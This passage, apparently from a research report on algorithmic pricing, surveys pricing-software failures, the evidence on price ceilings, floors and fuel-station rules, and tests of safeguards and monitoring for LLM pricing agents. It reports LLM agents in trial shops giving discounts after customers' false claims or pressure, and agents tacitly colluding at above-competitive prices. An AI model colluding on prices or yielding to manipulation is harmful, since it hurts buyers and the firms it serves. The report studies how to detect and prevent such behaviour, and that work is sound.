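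These listings had no working price floor. Even a floor well below cost would have blocked a price of 1p, but it would have had to be separate from the faulty software, RepricerExpress, because a floor stored there could have failed too.

ChannelX (2014) reports that a fix was in place by 8 pm, but RepricerExpress was still restoring the original prices after 11 pm. One seller phoned Amazon to stop the penny orders, but Amazon's warehouse still sent one out 24 hours later. Checking a price before the software posts it is therefore much more useful than an alert afterwards.

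### Software that learns from sales it has distorted

Other faults build up over weeks and never produce a ridiculous price. Airlines reserve some seats on each flight for passengers who will pay full fare and sell the rest at a discount. An empty seat earns nothing, so if the full fare is $100 and the discount fare is $70, holding a seat back is worthwhile only if the chance of selling it at full fare is above 70%. The airline therefore reserves slightly fewer seats than the full-fare demand it expects.

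Suppose 100 passengers want a flight with 100 seats. All of them would pay $100, but they take a $70 ticket if one is available. The software estimates full-fare demand from past full-fare sales and reserves 5% fewer seats than that:

1. On the first flight it reserves 95 seats. Five passengers get discounts, 95 pay full fare, and the airline earns $9,850.
2. The software records full-fare demand of 95, although it was really 100, and reserves 90 seats on the second flight. Ten passengers get discounts, and the airline earns $9,700.
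3. The software now records demand of 90 and reserves 86 seats. The airline earns $9,580.

By the fourteenth flight, the software reserves fewer than half the seats, and revenue is falling towards $7,000. The software's own discounts reduce full-fare sales, but it treats each drop in those sales as a drop in demand. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulated a more complex case. The flight again had 100 seats and fares in the same proportion. On average, 50 people would buy only a discount ticket, 50 would buy only a full-fare ticket, and 50 would take either but preferred the cheaper one. The best policy was to reserve 95 seats for full-fare passengers. An airline that wrongly assumed nobody was flexible, and never updated its estimates, would have reserved 70. When the airline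 kept updating its estimates from its sales, the number of reserved seats fell to the worst possible level, a much worse result than staying at 70.

Price limits wouldn't catch this, because both fares are permitted. The passengers in these examples gain at the airline's expense, but a similar mistake could push prices up. A shop that raises its prices keeps mainly the customers who care least about price, and software that learns only from those customers may underestimate how much buyers mind paying more.

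### Stale and wrong data

A pricing agent can also follow a sensible rule and set a bad price because its data are out of date. Suppose a shop pays $20 for a kettle and sets its price floor 10% above cost, at $22. The supplier raises its price to $28, but nobody updates the shop's records. The agent, still using the old cost, posts a price of $26. The software accepts it because the floor is based on the same old cost, and the shop loses $2 on every kettle it sells.

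Wrong data can do damage faster. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's European seller forum, several sellers describe a day when Amazon's data feed apparently added random shipping charges to some listings. Repricing tools compare total prices, including shipping. One seller said that a tool called BQool had subtracted the extra shipping from the item's price, so products that normally cost £6 sold for 67p. The seller had more than 300 sales and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each.

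These accounts come from sellers and don't include Amazon's explanation. Still, the mechanism is simple, and a fixed minimum price in pounds would have stopped it, unlike the kettle shop's floor.

### Surges in an emergency

Some price spikes cause harm even when the software works as its designers intended. Ride-hailing companies raise fares when requests outnumber available drivers. They intend the higher fare to attract more drivers and to leave the available rides to the people who value them most.

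In December 2014, as people tried to leave central Sydney during a café siege, Uber's fares there rose to about four times normal, with a reported minimum of A$100. Uber first defended the higher fares as a way to attract drivers, then offered free rides and refunds. Earlier that year, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit surge fares in emergencies, but that agreement didn't apply in Australia.

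A siege and a busy Saturday night can both appear in the data as a sudden jump in ride requests. On a Saturday night, a rider can wait half an hour, and a higher fare may persuade a driver at home to go out. In an emergency, though, riders may not be able to wait safely, and drivers may stay away whatever the fare. The high price then brings in fewer extra cars, and rides go to people who can afford them, who aren't necessarily those who most need to leave.

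### The Oasis ticket sale

When tickets for the Oasis reunion tour went on sale in August 2024, many fans thought dynamic pricing had caused the high prices. *Ticketmaster forced to change how it advertises tickets after Oasis row* reports that the organisers first advertised tickets at £148.50. After hours in online queues, some fans had minutes to decide whether to pay more than £350.

The UK's CMA investigated for a year and found no evidence that an algorithm had adjusted Ticketmaster's prices in real time. Cardell (2025), the regulator's chief executive, set out its two concerns in a letter to Parliament. Ticketmaster hadn't told people in the queue that standing tickets came at two prices and that only the more expensive ones would remain once the cheaper ones sold out. It had also sold "platinum" tickets at almost 2.5 times the standard price without properly explaining that they offered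 no more than some standard tickets in the same areas.

According to Music Week's *Competition and Markets Authority secures commitments on fair treatment of fans*, 10 million people queued, and the tour had set all the prices in advance, including higher tiers that were meant to undercut unofficial resellers. With that much demand, low prices would have left many fans without tickets and given resellers a large profit. High prices were to be expected, but fans could have been told about them before the last few minutes.

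Ticketmaster promised to announce tiered prices 24 hours before a sale, show the price range to people when they join a queue, tell them quickly when the cheaper tickets sell out, and avoid misleading labels. It must report to the regulator for two years. In its notice, reproduced in ICPEN's *UK CMA secures changes from Ticketmaster following Oasis tickets investigation*, the regulator explains that it made no finding on whether Ticketmaster had broken consumer law. Ticketmaster therefore overstated the outcome when it welcomed what it called confirmation that it had not, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Ticketmaster commits to clearer pricing after Oasis tour complaints* (2025).

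The case shows that counts of algorithmic price spikes based on public complaints can be wrong. A fan at the front of the queue cannot tell a fixed second price tier from a price that software has raised because of demand.

### Recent failures by AI agents

The clearest pricing failures by LLM agents in 2025 and 2026 were the discounts and giveaways in the trial shops. These happened because the agents acted on customers' false claims or gave in to pressure, not because of errors in the formula or the market data.

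The nearest LLM equivalent of the book spiral is Lee's simulated market, where GPT agents usually followed one another to prices well above the monopoly level. Training on text about ordinary prices may keep a language model from pricing a textbook at $23 million, but it didn't prevent the rise in Lee's market.

Few failures have been reported outside such trials, but this is weak evidence that failures are rare, because shops have little reason to publicise their pricing mistakes.

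### How common harmful spikes are

Incident reports can't show how often pricing errors happen, because people share news of a $23 million textbook but not of one that costs $8 too much, and nobody counts the millions of price changes that went normally. Eisen's team found the book spiral by accident, and he thought it very unlikely that it was the only one. Systematic data are less dramatic. Musolff, for example, found few undercut-and-reset cycles on Amazon, though the test for them was strict.

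The best evidence on sudden spikes comes from supermarkets with electronic shelf labels, small screens that let a shop change a price without printing a new tag. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* describes a study by Robert Sanders, Ioannis Stamatopoulos and Robert Bray of more than 180 million product observations from 2019 to 2024. The data come from 114 stores in four US states, all owned by one chain that introduced the labels gradually from October 2022.

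The researchers looked for short, unexplained price rises, the pattern that surge pricing would leave. Before stores installed the labels, such rises affected 0.005% of products on a given day, or one in 20,000. TechSpot's *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing* reports that the share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points afterwards, to about one in 18,000. Ordinary price changes were far more common. Coupons in the News' *Nothing to fear here* (2025) reports that about 4.5% of a store's prices changed on an average day, and that the labels barely altered this.

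This is strong evidence that one chain didn't use its labels for surge pricing, but much weaker evidence about pricing agents. Prices in the study usually changed across the whole chain at once, so the labels made changes cheaper, but software wasn't setting each store's prices in response to local demand. The study also wouldn't detect a slow rise in all prices, or discounts that only some customers receive.

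In McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos argues that grocers have little to gain from price surges, because they depend on customers coming back and because it is hard to measure how shoppers respond to a price. The first reason seems solid, but the second could weaken as software gets better at estimating demand.

Critics worry about how shops will use digital shelf labels in the future, which a study of prices up to 2024 can't settle. A report from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, argues that the labels connect shop shelves to the kind of pricing systems that online retailers use (Glottmann and Cosby, *Priced Out, Pushed Out*, 2026). A similar concern led New Jersey to freeze new installations for a year while it studies the labels, according to Fortune's *Digital shelf labels are supposed to save shoppers money* (2026).

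A ban would also block useful price changes. Stamatopoulos and two co-authors studied two European grocery chains as they installed digital labels, including a British chain that used them for 940 perishable products. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* reports their conclusion that easier price changes reduce food waste and benefit shoppers and grocers. A markdown on food about to expire reflects a real change in the stock, and shoppers who don't want the older food can buy the fresher item.

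## Tests of price floors, ceilings and limits on price changes

Price limits work well against absurd prices, such as those in the book spiral and the penny sales. Their effect on prices that are merely too high is less clear. Researchers have hardly tested limits on competing pricing programs, so most of the evidence comes from calculations, experiments with human participants, and credit card and fuel markets where governments set the limits.

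### How low a ceiling has to be

In the standard market, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. A ceiling of 2.50 never binds, because even firms that collude perfectly charge less.

Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling at 1.60 and both firms charge that. Each sells to 45.4 of the 100 buyers and earns 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.7 under monopoly. The firms still get about 43% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, but buyers avoid about 70% of the loss in consumer surplus that the monopoly price would cause.

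A price of 1.60 is also easier to sustain than 1.92. The best a firm can do by undercutting is to charge about 1.53, which raises its profit for one round from 27.249 to 27.773. If its rival then charges the competitive price forever, the cut doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ (27.773 − 27.249) ÷ (27.773 − 22.293) = 0.524 ÷ 5.480 ≈ 0.10

The same calculation gave 0.39 for the monopoly price. The table shows the results for other ceilings, assuming the firms charge the highest profitable price.

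| Ceiling | Price | Share of the gain from collusion that firms keep | Share of the loss that buyers still bear | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 2.50 | 1.92 | 100% | 100% | 0.39 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 71% | 53% | 0.17 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 43% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 10% | 7% | 0.02 |

The last column doesn't mean that a ceiling makes collusion easier. Without a ceiling, the firms could still have chosen 1.60 and would have needed the same patience to hold it. The ceiling only removes the more profitable prices above it. In this model, it can raise prices only if firms use it as a target when they would otherwise have failed to settle on a high price.

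To set the ceiling at 1.60, the regulator has to know roughly what the competitive price is, which changes with costs. If the cost of each product rose from 1 to 1.20, the competitive price would be about 1.65, and the ceiling would force prices below it. In *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, a review of fuel price rules, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026) point out that a regulator would constantly need detailed cost data. They cite evidence from Hungary that a rigid cap on fuel prices can drive sellers out of the market, which weakens competition and can leave prices higher after the cap ends.

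A seller has no reason to set itself a ceiling of 1.60. The ceiling that Fish and colleagues gave their agents was well above the monopoly price and did not prevent supracompetitive prices. A tighter ceiling could still have helped in some later experiments. Two GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 and earned barely more than the competitive profit, so a ceiling of 1.92 would have made both the sellers and their customers better off. It would have corrected this pricing mistake but still allowed the most profitable form of collusion.

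A ceiling also does little to limit discrimination because, unlike a fairness constraint, it allows any gap between the prices buyers pay, as long as those prices stay below the ceiling. In the earlier market, where ten buyers would pay up to 10 and ten would pay up to 6, personalised prices took 40 in surplus from the first group. A ceiling of 8 would return half of that to them.

### Whether a ceiling becomes the price everyone charges

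Firms that can't talk to each other have trouble agreeing on a high price because there are many to choose from. A legal price ceiling is an obvious candidate for a focal point, a choice that stands out so that each firm can expect the others to pick it.

The best-known evidence is from American credit cards in the 1980s, when most issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates. Well over half charged exactly the ceiling. They might have charged more if the law had let them, so Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, used a statistical model to separate issuers held down by the ceiling from issuers that matched it but would have charged less without it. They concluded that tacit collusion at the ceiling was common in the early 1980s and had weakened by the end of the decade, as card companies began to compete nationally. In their 2001 working paper,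 they found that tacit collusion was more likely in concentrated markets and less likely where the ceiling was higher.

Laboratory experiments with human participants did not find that price ceilings help sellers collude by giving them a focal point. In Engelmann and Normann's *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009), markets with a ceiling had lower prices than markets without one. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too hard, so they designed one to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. Collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and prices stayed close to the competitive level.

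One plausible reason for the difference is that the credit card result is partly wrong. Knittel and Stango couldn't observe what each issuer would have charged without a ceiling. If their model estimated that rate too low, some issuers that charged the ceiling only because the law barred a higher rate would look like colluders. Engelmann and Müller suggest that field studies may need to be reinterpreted.

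The other reason is that a focal point gives firms a price to aim for but doesn't stop them from undercutting it. Laboratory participants met for an hour or two and mostly competed even without a ceiling, so a target was of little use to them. Card issuers faced the same local rivals for years and had more to lose from a price war. This seems the better explanation, since it also fits the decline in collusion when new competitors arrived.

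Evidence from fuel markets tends to agree with the evidence from credit cards. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of weekly petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada from 1999 to 2007. Prices were higher in cities whose provinces had introduced ceilings than in comparison cities in Ontario and Quebec, but the study could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. Provinces may also have introduced ceilings because they expected prices to rise.

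There appears to be no published experiment that varies the ceiling for competing pricing programs and leaves everything else the same. Earlier studies offer a few hints:

- Amazon sellers' resetting software jumps straight to the ceiling its owner has set, so a lower ceiling would directly lower the average price.
- When buyers had no option to leave, identical upper confidence bound programs raised their prices to the highest one available.
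- In Lee's markets, every Claude agent opened at the midpoint of the permitted range, so a lower ceiling would probably have lowered its first price.

In the last case the limit influenced the price without binding, which wouldn't normally happen with a rule-based program. This influence could raise or lower prices, since a high ceiling might lead a language model to open with a higher price.

Competing sellers also have to know a price limit for it to serve as a focal point. A rival can't see the ceiling a seller enters in its repricing tool, so the risk comes mainly from legal ceilings and any default limits that a software supplier gives all its customers.

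### Floors

A price floor prevents ruinous errors if its owner keeps it up to date and stores it outside the software that might fail. But a floor set above the competitive price raises prices directly.

Suppose both firms in the standard market have a floor of 1.60. Each would like to undercut the other by charging 1.53, but neither can. Both charge 1.60 and earn 27.2, even if they care only about the current round. The floor therefore guarantees them 43% of the gain from collusion without any collusion. Under a ceiling of 1.60, competition can still push the price down to 1.47.

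A firm can gain from a floor that applies only to itself. If firm 1 never charges less than 1.60 and firm 2 learns this from firm 1's prices, firm 2's most profitable price is 1.53. Firm 1 then earns 23.6 and firm 2 earns 27.8, both above the competitive profit of 22.3. A high floor therefore doesn't prove that a seller is only trying to avoid losses.

Governments have sometimes imposed such floors on purpose. MacKay and Weinstein describe how price tags and new discount strategies set off fierce price cutting among American shops in the 1920s. The government responded during the Depression with laws and industry codes that limited price cuts. Some scholars think this was a mistake, and MacKay and Weinstein quote one economic historian who blames the law behind the codes for holding back the recovery.

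In theory, floors can also help buyers by limiting how hard firms can punish a price cut. Suppose the firms respond to a cut by selling at cost, 1.00, for one round and then return to 1.92. They earn nothing in the punishment round, so the firm that cut its price loses 33.75, compared with the 7.42 it gained from the cut. This deters the cut if δ is at least 0.22. With a floor of 1.20, each firm would earn 9.8 in the punishment round, and δ would have to be at least 0.31. With a floor of 1.47, the harshest punishment left is charging the competitive price forever, which deters the cut only if δ is at least 0.39.

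This is unlikely to matter much for software that reprices every few minutes, because its discount factor is far above any of these thresholds. The threat of retaliation may also matter less than it appears to. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the Q-learning simulations of Calvano and colleagues, then switched off learning. In 914 of 1,024 pairs of agents, prices returned to the same pattern after every disturbance. A forced price increase set off the same apparent retaliation as a forced cut. The study concludes that high prices last because the agents never try the price cuts that would be profitable.

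If so, a floor that weakens punishment would leave prices unchanged. Some evidence for punishment remains, because the original agents priced much lower when they had no memory or little patience. But the study gives regulators even less reason to hope that floors will break up collusion.

### Limits on the size and frequency of changes

A cap on the size of each change slows a spiral without stopping it. In the book spiral, prices rose by about 27% a day, so a $100 book would have reached $527 after a week. If each seller had capped its changes at 5%, the book would have cost about $141 by then. The cap is useful only if somebody checks the prices in the meantime, and it also delays sensible changes, such as a rise after a supplier raises its prices.

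The effect of such a cap on collusion is harder to predict. A firm charging 1.92 and limited to 5% changes could cut its price only to 1.83 in the first round, which would reduce its gain from undercutting from 7.4 to 4.2. The smaller gain makes undercutting less attractive, which is bad for buyers. But the cap would also limit the rival's response, which weakens the threat of retaliation. No experiment with competing algorithms seems to have tested which effect is larger.

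Limits on how often firms can change prices have more support in theory. MacKay and Weinstein propose regulating when and how firms set prices because they think antitrust law can't address high prices that don't depend on collusion. In Brown and MacKay's model, where one firm can change its prices faster than the other, prices would fall to the competitive level if a rule made both firms set prices at the same time and keep them for the same period.

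The rule would do almost nothing against the threat of a price war. If a firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, its discount factor is below 0.39 only if prices stay fixed for about nine years at a time.

Limiting how often prices can change could stop some algorithms from learning to collude in a live market, but it would restrain older Q-learning agents far more than newer GPT-4 agents. At one price change a day, the 400,000 rounds that Q-learning agents need would take about 1,100 years. The GPT-4 agents needed no more than 300 rounds, which would take ten months.

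### Fuel stations that can raise prices only once a day

Several governments have limited how often fuel stations can change their prices. Most of the evidence below is from the review by Breiderhoff and Dewenter.

| Place and start | Rule | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2001 | Stations set one price a day and keep it for 24 hours | Fell at first, then stations learned to coordinate again |
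| Austria, 2009 | Increases only once a day, at midnight; cuts at any time | One study found lower prices, especially for petrol, with a fading effect; another found no significant change |
| Austria, 2011 | Increases only at noon; an official website also shows the prices of only the five cheapest of the ten nearest stations | One study found lower prices, but can't separate the rule from the website |
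| Germany, April 2026 | Increases only at noon; cuts at any time | Petrol margins rose in the first two weeks |

The rules made prices change less often. The Australian case shows that short studies can mislead, because a new rule can disrupt coordination only until firms adapt.

Germany's rule is the most relevant to pricing agents, since software now sets most fuel prices there. Before April 2026, stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compares margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began, with the margin measured as the pre-tax price minus the wholesale price. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or roughly 7 cents with VAT. Diesel margins were already too erratic before the rule to show a clear effect.

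*Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) offers an explanation without collusion. Suppose a station's best price this afternoon will be €2.00 if demand is weak and €2.10 if it is strong, and the station won't know which until 3 pm. If it can change its price freely, it might start at €2.05 and adjust. Under the noon rule, a station that starts at €2.05 can't go up to €2.10 later, so it may start at €2.10 and come down if demand is weak. Drivers then pay more in the first few hours and no less afterwards.

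A fixed hour for increases may also help stations coordinate. Normally, the first station to raise its price loses customers until the others follow. If every station raises its price at noon, none loses customers by going first.

The German estimate is preliminary. The rule took effect at all stations on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and the period included Easter and an oil shock caused by the war with Iran. Fuel stations are also slow to pass on falls in wholesale prices, so margins can widen for a while without any new rule. Jung and colleagues control for holidays and use a three-day average of wholesale prices, but that average may not capture a longer delay.

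Later reports are consistent with their finding. In June, the German government's first review found that fuel had probably not become cheaper but that prices were steadier over the day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. But the motoring club ADAC found that the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices was the largest ever. Both can be true, because stations changed prices less often but raised them by much more at noon. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for fall in prices had not come by September.

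In December 2026 the governing parties moved to abolish the noon rule for petrol stations at the end of the year. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Die 12-Uhr-Regel für Tankstellen soll fallen* reports that prices jumped by more than 20 cents at noon on many days. The average station changed its prices 22 times a day in the first quarter and eight times a day in the second. Drivers who could fill up in the morning got the lowest prices, but many people can't choose when they drive. Stations broke the rule more than 1.5 million times, or about 100 times each, mostly close to noon.

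The parties plan to introduce a temporary cap on fuel prices in January. Sepp Müller, one of their politicians, warned that if the noon rule stayed alongside the cap, stations might raise their prices to the maximum every day. The cap could then become a focal point for prices, and dropping the noon rule would remove only one of the ways stations could coordinate on it.

### Approval by a person

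A firm can also have an employee approve prices before the software posts them. Anyone would have stopped a $23 million textbook or a 1p mobile phone. But a person can't check every price. A shop that reprices 10,000 products every 15 minutes sets 960,000 prices a day, and checking each for ten seconds would take more than 330 people working eight-hour shifts.

Firms therefore tend to send only unusual changes for approval. A review of every change above 20% would have caught the book spiral on its first cycle, but it would miss a climb from 1.47 to 1.92 in 1% steps, which takes only 27 changes. Even an employee who saw the final price would have no obvious reason to reject it, because profits would be up and nobody would know the competitive price.

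The laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a program that charges the monopoly price of 4 as long as its competitor does. If the competitor cuts its price, the program charges the competitive price of 1 and returns to 4 only once both firms have charged 1 in the same round. An employee who undercuts such a program might soon reduce their own firm's profits, so a manager has a financial reason to approve the high price.

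Little public data exists on how often staff override pricing software. The main figure is for American rents, where managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of recommendations. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether managers raised or lowered the rents they changed, and whether they accepted the rest because they agreed or because accepting was easier.

Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of coordination among users of the same software in the rental market, even though people could reject any rent the software suggested.

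## Tests of other safeguards and of monitoring

Price limits do little against prices that are merely too high, so researchers have tried other safeguards. They have told agents not to collude, reduced the profits agents see when prices are high, retrained the agents and changed the markets they compete in. Other researchers have worked on monitoring, which uses a seller's prices or records to judge whether it is competing.

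### Telling an agent not to collude

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without specifying how. In five runs, the average price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.

At 1.04, each seller earns about 2.2 a round, compared with more than 22 at either 2.31 or the competitive price, so the instruction costs each seller about nine tenths of its profit. Buyers gain at first, but a shop with rent to pay would soon have to close or delete the instruction. If both sellers had a price floor of 1.40, each would earn at least 19.1 a round, but they would need a good estimate of the competitive price to choose that floor.

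The instruction seems to have made the agents compete as hard as possible instead of pricing sensibly on their own. GPT-5-mini agents with a short-term goal already charged 1.05 without the instruction, and they charged 1.03 with it. Only pairs in which one agent had no data on its rival's prices ended near the competitive price. Their average fell from 2.09 to 1.44.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning and got a weaker result. Garra copied the two-firm setup of Fish and colleagues, including its profit and undercutting prompts, but used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". The table also covers two stronger measures, with seven runs for each prompt.

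| Measure | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price | Runs above it, profit prompt | Runs above it, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

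With the profit prompt, the warning removed just over half the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, prices started below the competitive level and rose slightly.

The wording may explain much of the difference between the two studies. An instruction to avoid collusion tells the agent what to do, whereas Garra's warning only describes a risk, and an agent that doesn't know the competitive price can't tell whether its own price is "supra-competitive". The models also differ. GPT-5-mini went to extremes with or without the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3.1 started much closer to the competitive price. Nobody has tried both texts on both models, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

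Telling an agent what to aim for may work better than telling it what to avoid. In Tran and Yu's experiment, telling GPT-5.2 to maximise only current profit brought its price close to the competitive level. But a similar goal brought GPT-5-mini's price almost down to cost, so a firm would have to test the wording on the model it uses.

Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profit, and Keppo and colleagues think it would be impractical for a regulator to check whether firms had done so. The CMA still advises firms to add one, to reduce their own legal risk.

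### A penalty and an extra seller

Garra's penalty reduces the profit figure that the agent sees after each round. It is based on a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles at, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by accumulated damages:

- Chance of detection = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average overpricing − 0.2) + 0.5 × latest rise in overpricing
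- Accumulated damages = 0.9 × last round's damages + 0.15 × (price − 1.47) × sales

Overpricing is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the average covers 25 rounds. Negative terms count as zero, and no penalty applies before round 25.

If both firms keep charging 1.73, overpricing is 0.57, the chance of detection is 31%, and damages build up to about 16.5. The penalty is 5.2 a round, which reduces each firm's profit from 31.2 to 26.0. At the monopoly price, the penalty would be about 16 and each firm would keep less than 18.

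By this formula, the two firms would jointly do best at about 1.65, where each would keep almost 27. The agents with the profit prompt averaged 1.51, so the penalty lowered their prices further than was most profitable for them. Garra's agents didn't know the formula, and their plans never clearly showed that they had noticed a regulator. They may simply have reacted to falling profits at prices that had earned more before round 25. A real firm would know that it was paying damages and could look for the price that left it the most profit after paying them. The regulator in the experiment also knew the exact competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

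The extra seller had the largest effect. It set a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round, without using a language model. With a third seller in the market, the competitive price for the two agents fell from 1.47 to 1.39, and they charged less than that in all 14 runs.

Adding a third seller doesn't always lower the price. When Keppo and colleagues put three patient agents in a market instead of two, the price rose from 1.80 to 2.00. Garra's extra seller differed from those agents because it never matched its rivals' price increases, so they could not lead it to charge a high price. But someone would have to run such a business, with real stock, in every market that needed one.

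Agents also appear to have written about price wars nearly as often with the warning as without it, in about 36 sentences per run compared with 38. Garra reports far fewer such sentences with the warning, 503 compared with 1,610, but the smaller count appears to come from 14 runs and the larger one from 42. The price results are more solid, but they come from a single model and seven runs per prompt, and Garra rightly calls them exploratory.

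### Retraining the agent

A developer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each gains by betraying the other. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other, the moral version, also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

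Pairs of agents then competed in the standard market for 300 rounds. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Agents | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least with both prompts, and the wording of the prompt affected them least. But three runs are very few, and moral preferences don't explain the result well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral version learned to cooperate with the other player. In the pricing game, the other player is the competing seller, and buyers aren't players. An agent choosing the price it wants both sellers to charge would choose the monopoly price of 1.92. The self-interested version also charged less than ordinary GPT-4o, so some of the drop may come from training on any consistent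 strategy.

Firms might not choose the moral version either. When a moral agent competed with a self-interested one under the profit prompt, the moral agent charged 1.68 and the self-interested one charged 1.66. At those prices, the self-interested agent earns about 7% more.

### Algorithms that provably cannot collude

Experiments can't rule out collusion in untested markets. Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a large class of learning algorithms ends up at competitive prices.

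A price is dominated if some other price would have earned more in nearly every past round. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if it almost never charges dominated prices once it has had enough rounds to learn.

Suppose two such algorithms compete in the standard market and can charge up to 1.92. Whatever the rival charges, 1.66 earns more than any higher price, so both algorithms eventually stop charging more than 1.66. Once they do, 1.55 earns more than any higher price, so the highest price they charge falls to 1.55, then to 1.51, 1.49 and eventually about 1.47. They stop charging prices that are too low through the same process.

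Real software chooses from a list of prices, so the result is slightly less exact. If neighbouring prices on the list are at most 0.03 apart, the share of rounds in which both prices are within 0.06 of the competitive price approaches 100%.

The class includes the algorithms in the earlier proof by Bichler and colleagues, such as Exp3, and many others. It also includes algorithms that remember past prices, if they run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation, so memory alone doesn't allow these algorithms to collude.

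Q-learning falls outside the class because it also counts future profit. It can learn to reject a price that has earned more in every round so far if charging that price tends to start a price war. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, because any sufficiently clever agent could do the same. Their guarantee does not cover a language model told to maximise long-run profit.

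The proof also assumes two identical firms whose costs and demand never change, and it sets no limit on how long learning may take. It requires both firms to use algorithms from the class. Some firms would have a business reason to do so, since den Boer and colleagues found that a firm facing a Q-learning rival earned more by switching from Q-learning to Exp3.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

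An online marketplace can reward price cuts by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. According to Keppo and colleagues, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that this can destabilise collusion, in work on Q-learning agents.

Suppose a platform displays only the cheaper of the two sellers in the standard market, and lets them share the spot equally if their prices match. Together, they earn the most by both charging 1.80, which gives each a profit of 27.6. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole spot and earns about 55. Undercutting therefore doubles its profit for that round, instead of raising it by about a fifth as it would if both sellers were displayed.

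The threat of retaliation could still keep prices high. If sellers respond to a price cut by pricing at cost forever, they can sustain a high price as long as their discount factor is at least 0.50, compared with 0.39 without the rule. Software that reprices every few minutes has a discount factor far above 0.50. But steering could work by making it harder for algorithms to learn to keep prices high.

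Buyers also lose some choice when the platform hides a product, because some in this market prefer the hidden one. Buyers as a whole are better off only if the price falls below about 1.75. At 1.80, they would be slightly worse off than with both products available at 1.92.

Amazon's "Buy Now" button already steers buyers in a similar way, and some sellers there use resetting to undo the price cuts it encourages. Steering can therefore start a price war but may not sustain it. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may also not want prices to fall far.

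### Screening market prices

A price screen is a search for markets where prices seem too high or move together in suspicious ways. The CMA is screening for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. Its article gives no error rates for the screening.

Screening needs little data, because many prices are public, but prices alone are ambiguous. In the standard market, a price of 1.65 could result from collusion or from a cost of 1.20 instead of 1.00. A screen that doesn't include costs could flag a market without collusion after a supplier raises its prices. It could also miss collusion that has kept prices high for years, because the data would show no change.

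Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets have colluding sellers, and a screen flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the others. It would flag 16 colluding markets and 49 innocent ones, so about three quarters of the resulting investigations would find no collusion.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that existing detection methods mostly test whether prices are too high, so they miss sellers who coordinate when to raise and lower their prices while each seller's own prices look competitive.

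### Checking whether a seller could have earned more

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on a seller's own records. A seller that competes should charge roughly the most profitable price, given what its rivals charge. If it keeps charging more than that, something other than competition is keeping its price high.

The audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging other prices. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the same rounds if rivals' prices had stayed the same. Regret is the total gain from these replacements divided by the total number of rounds.

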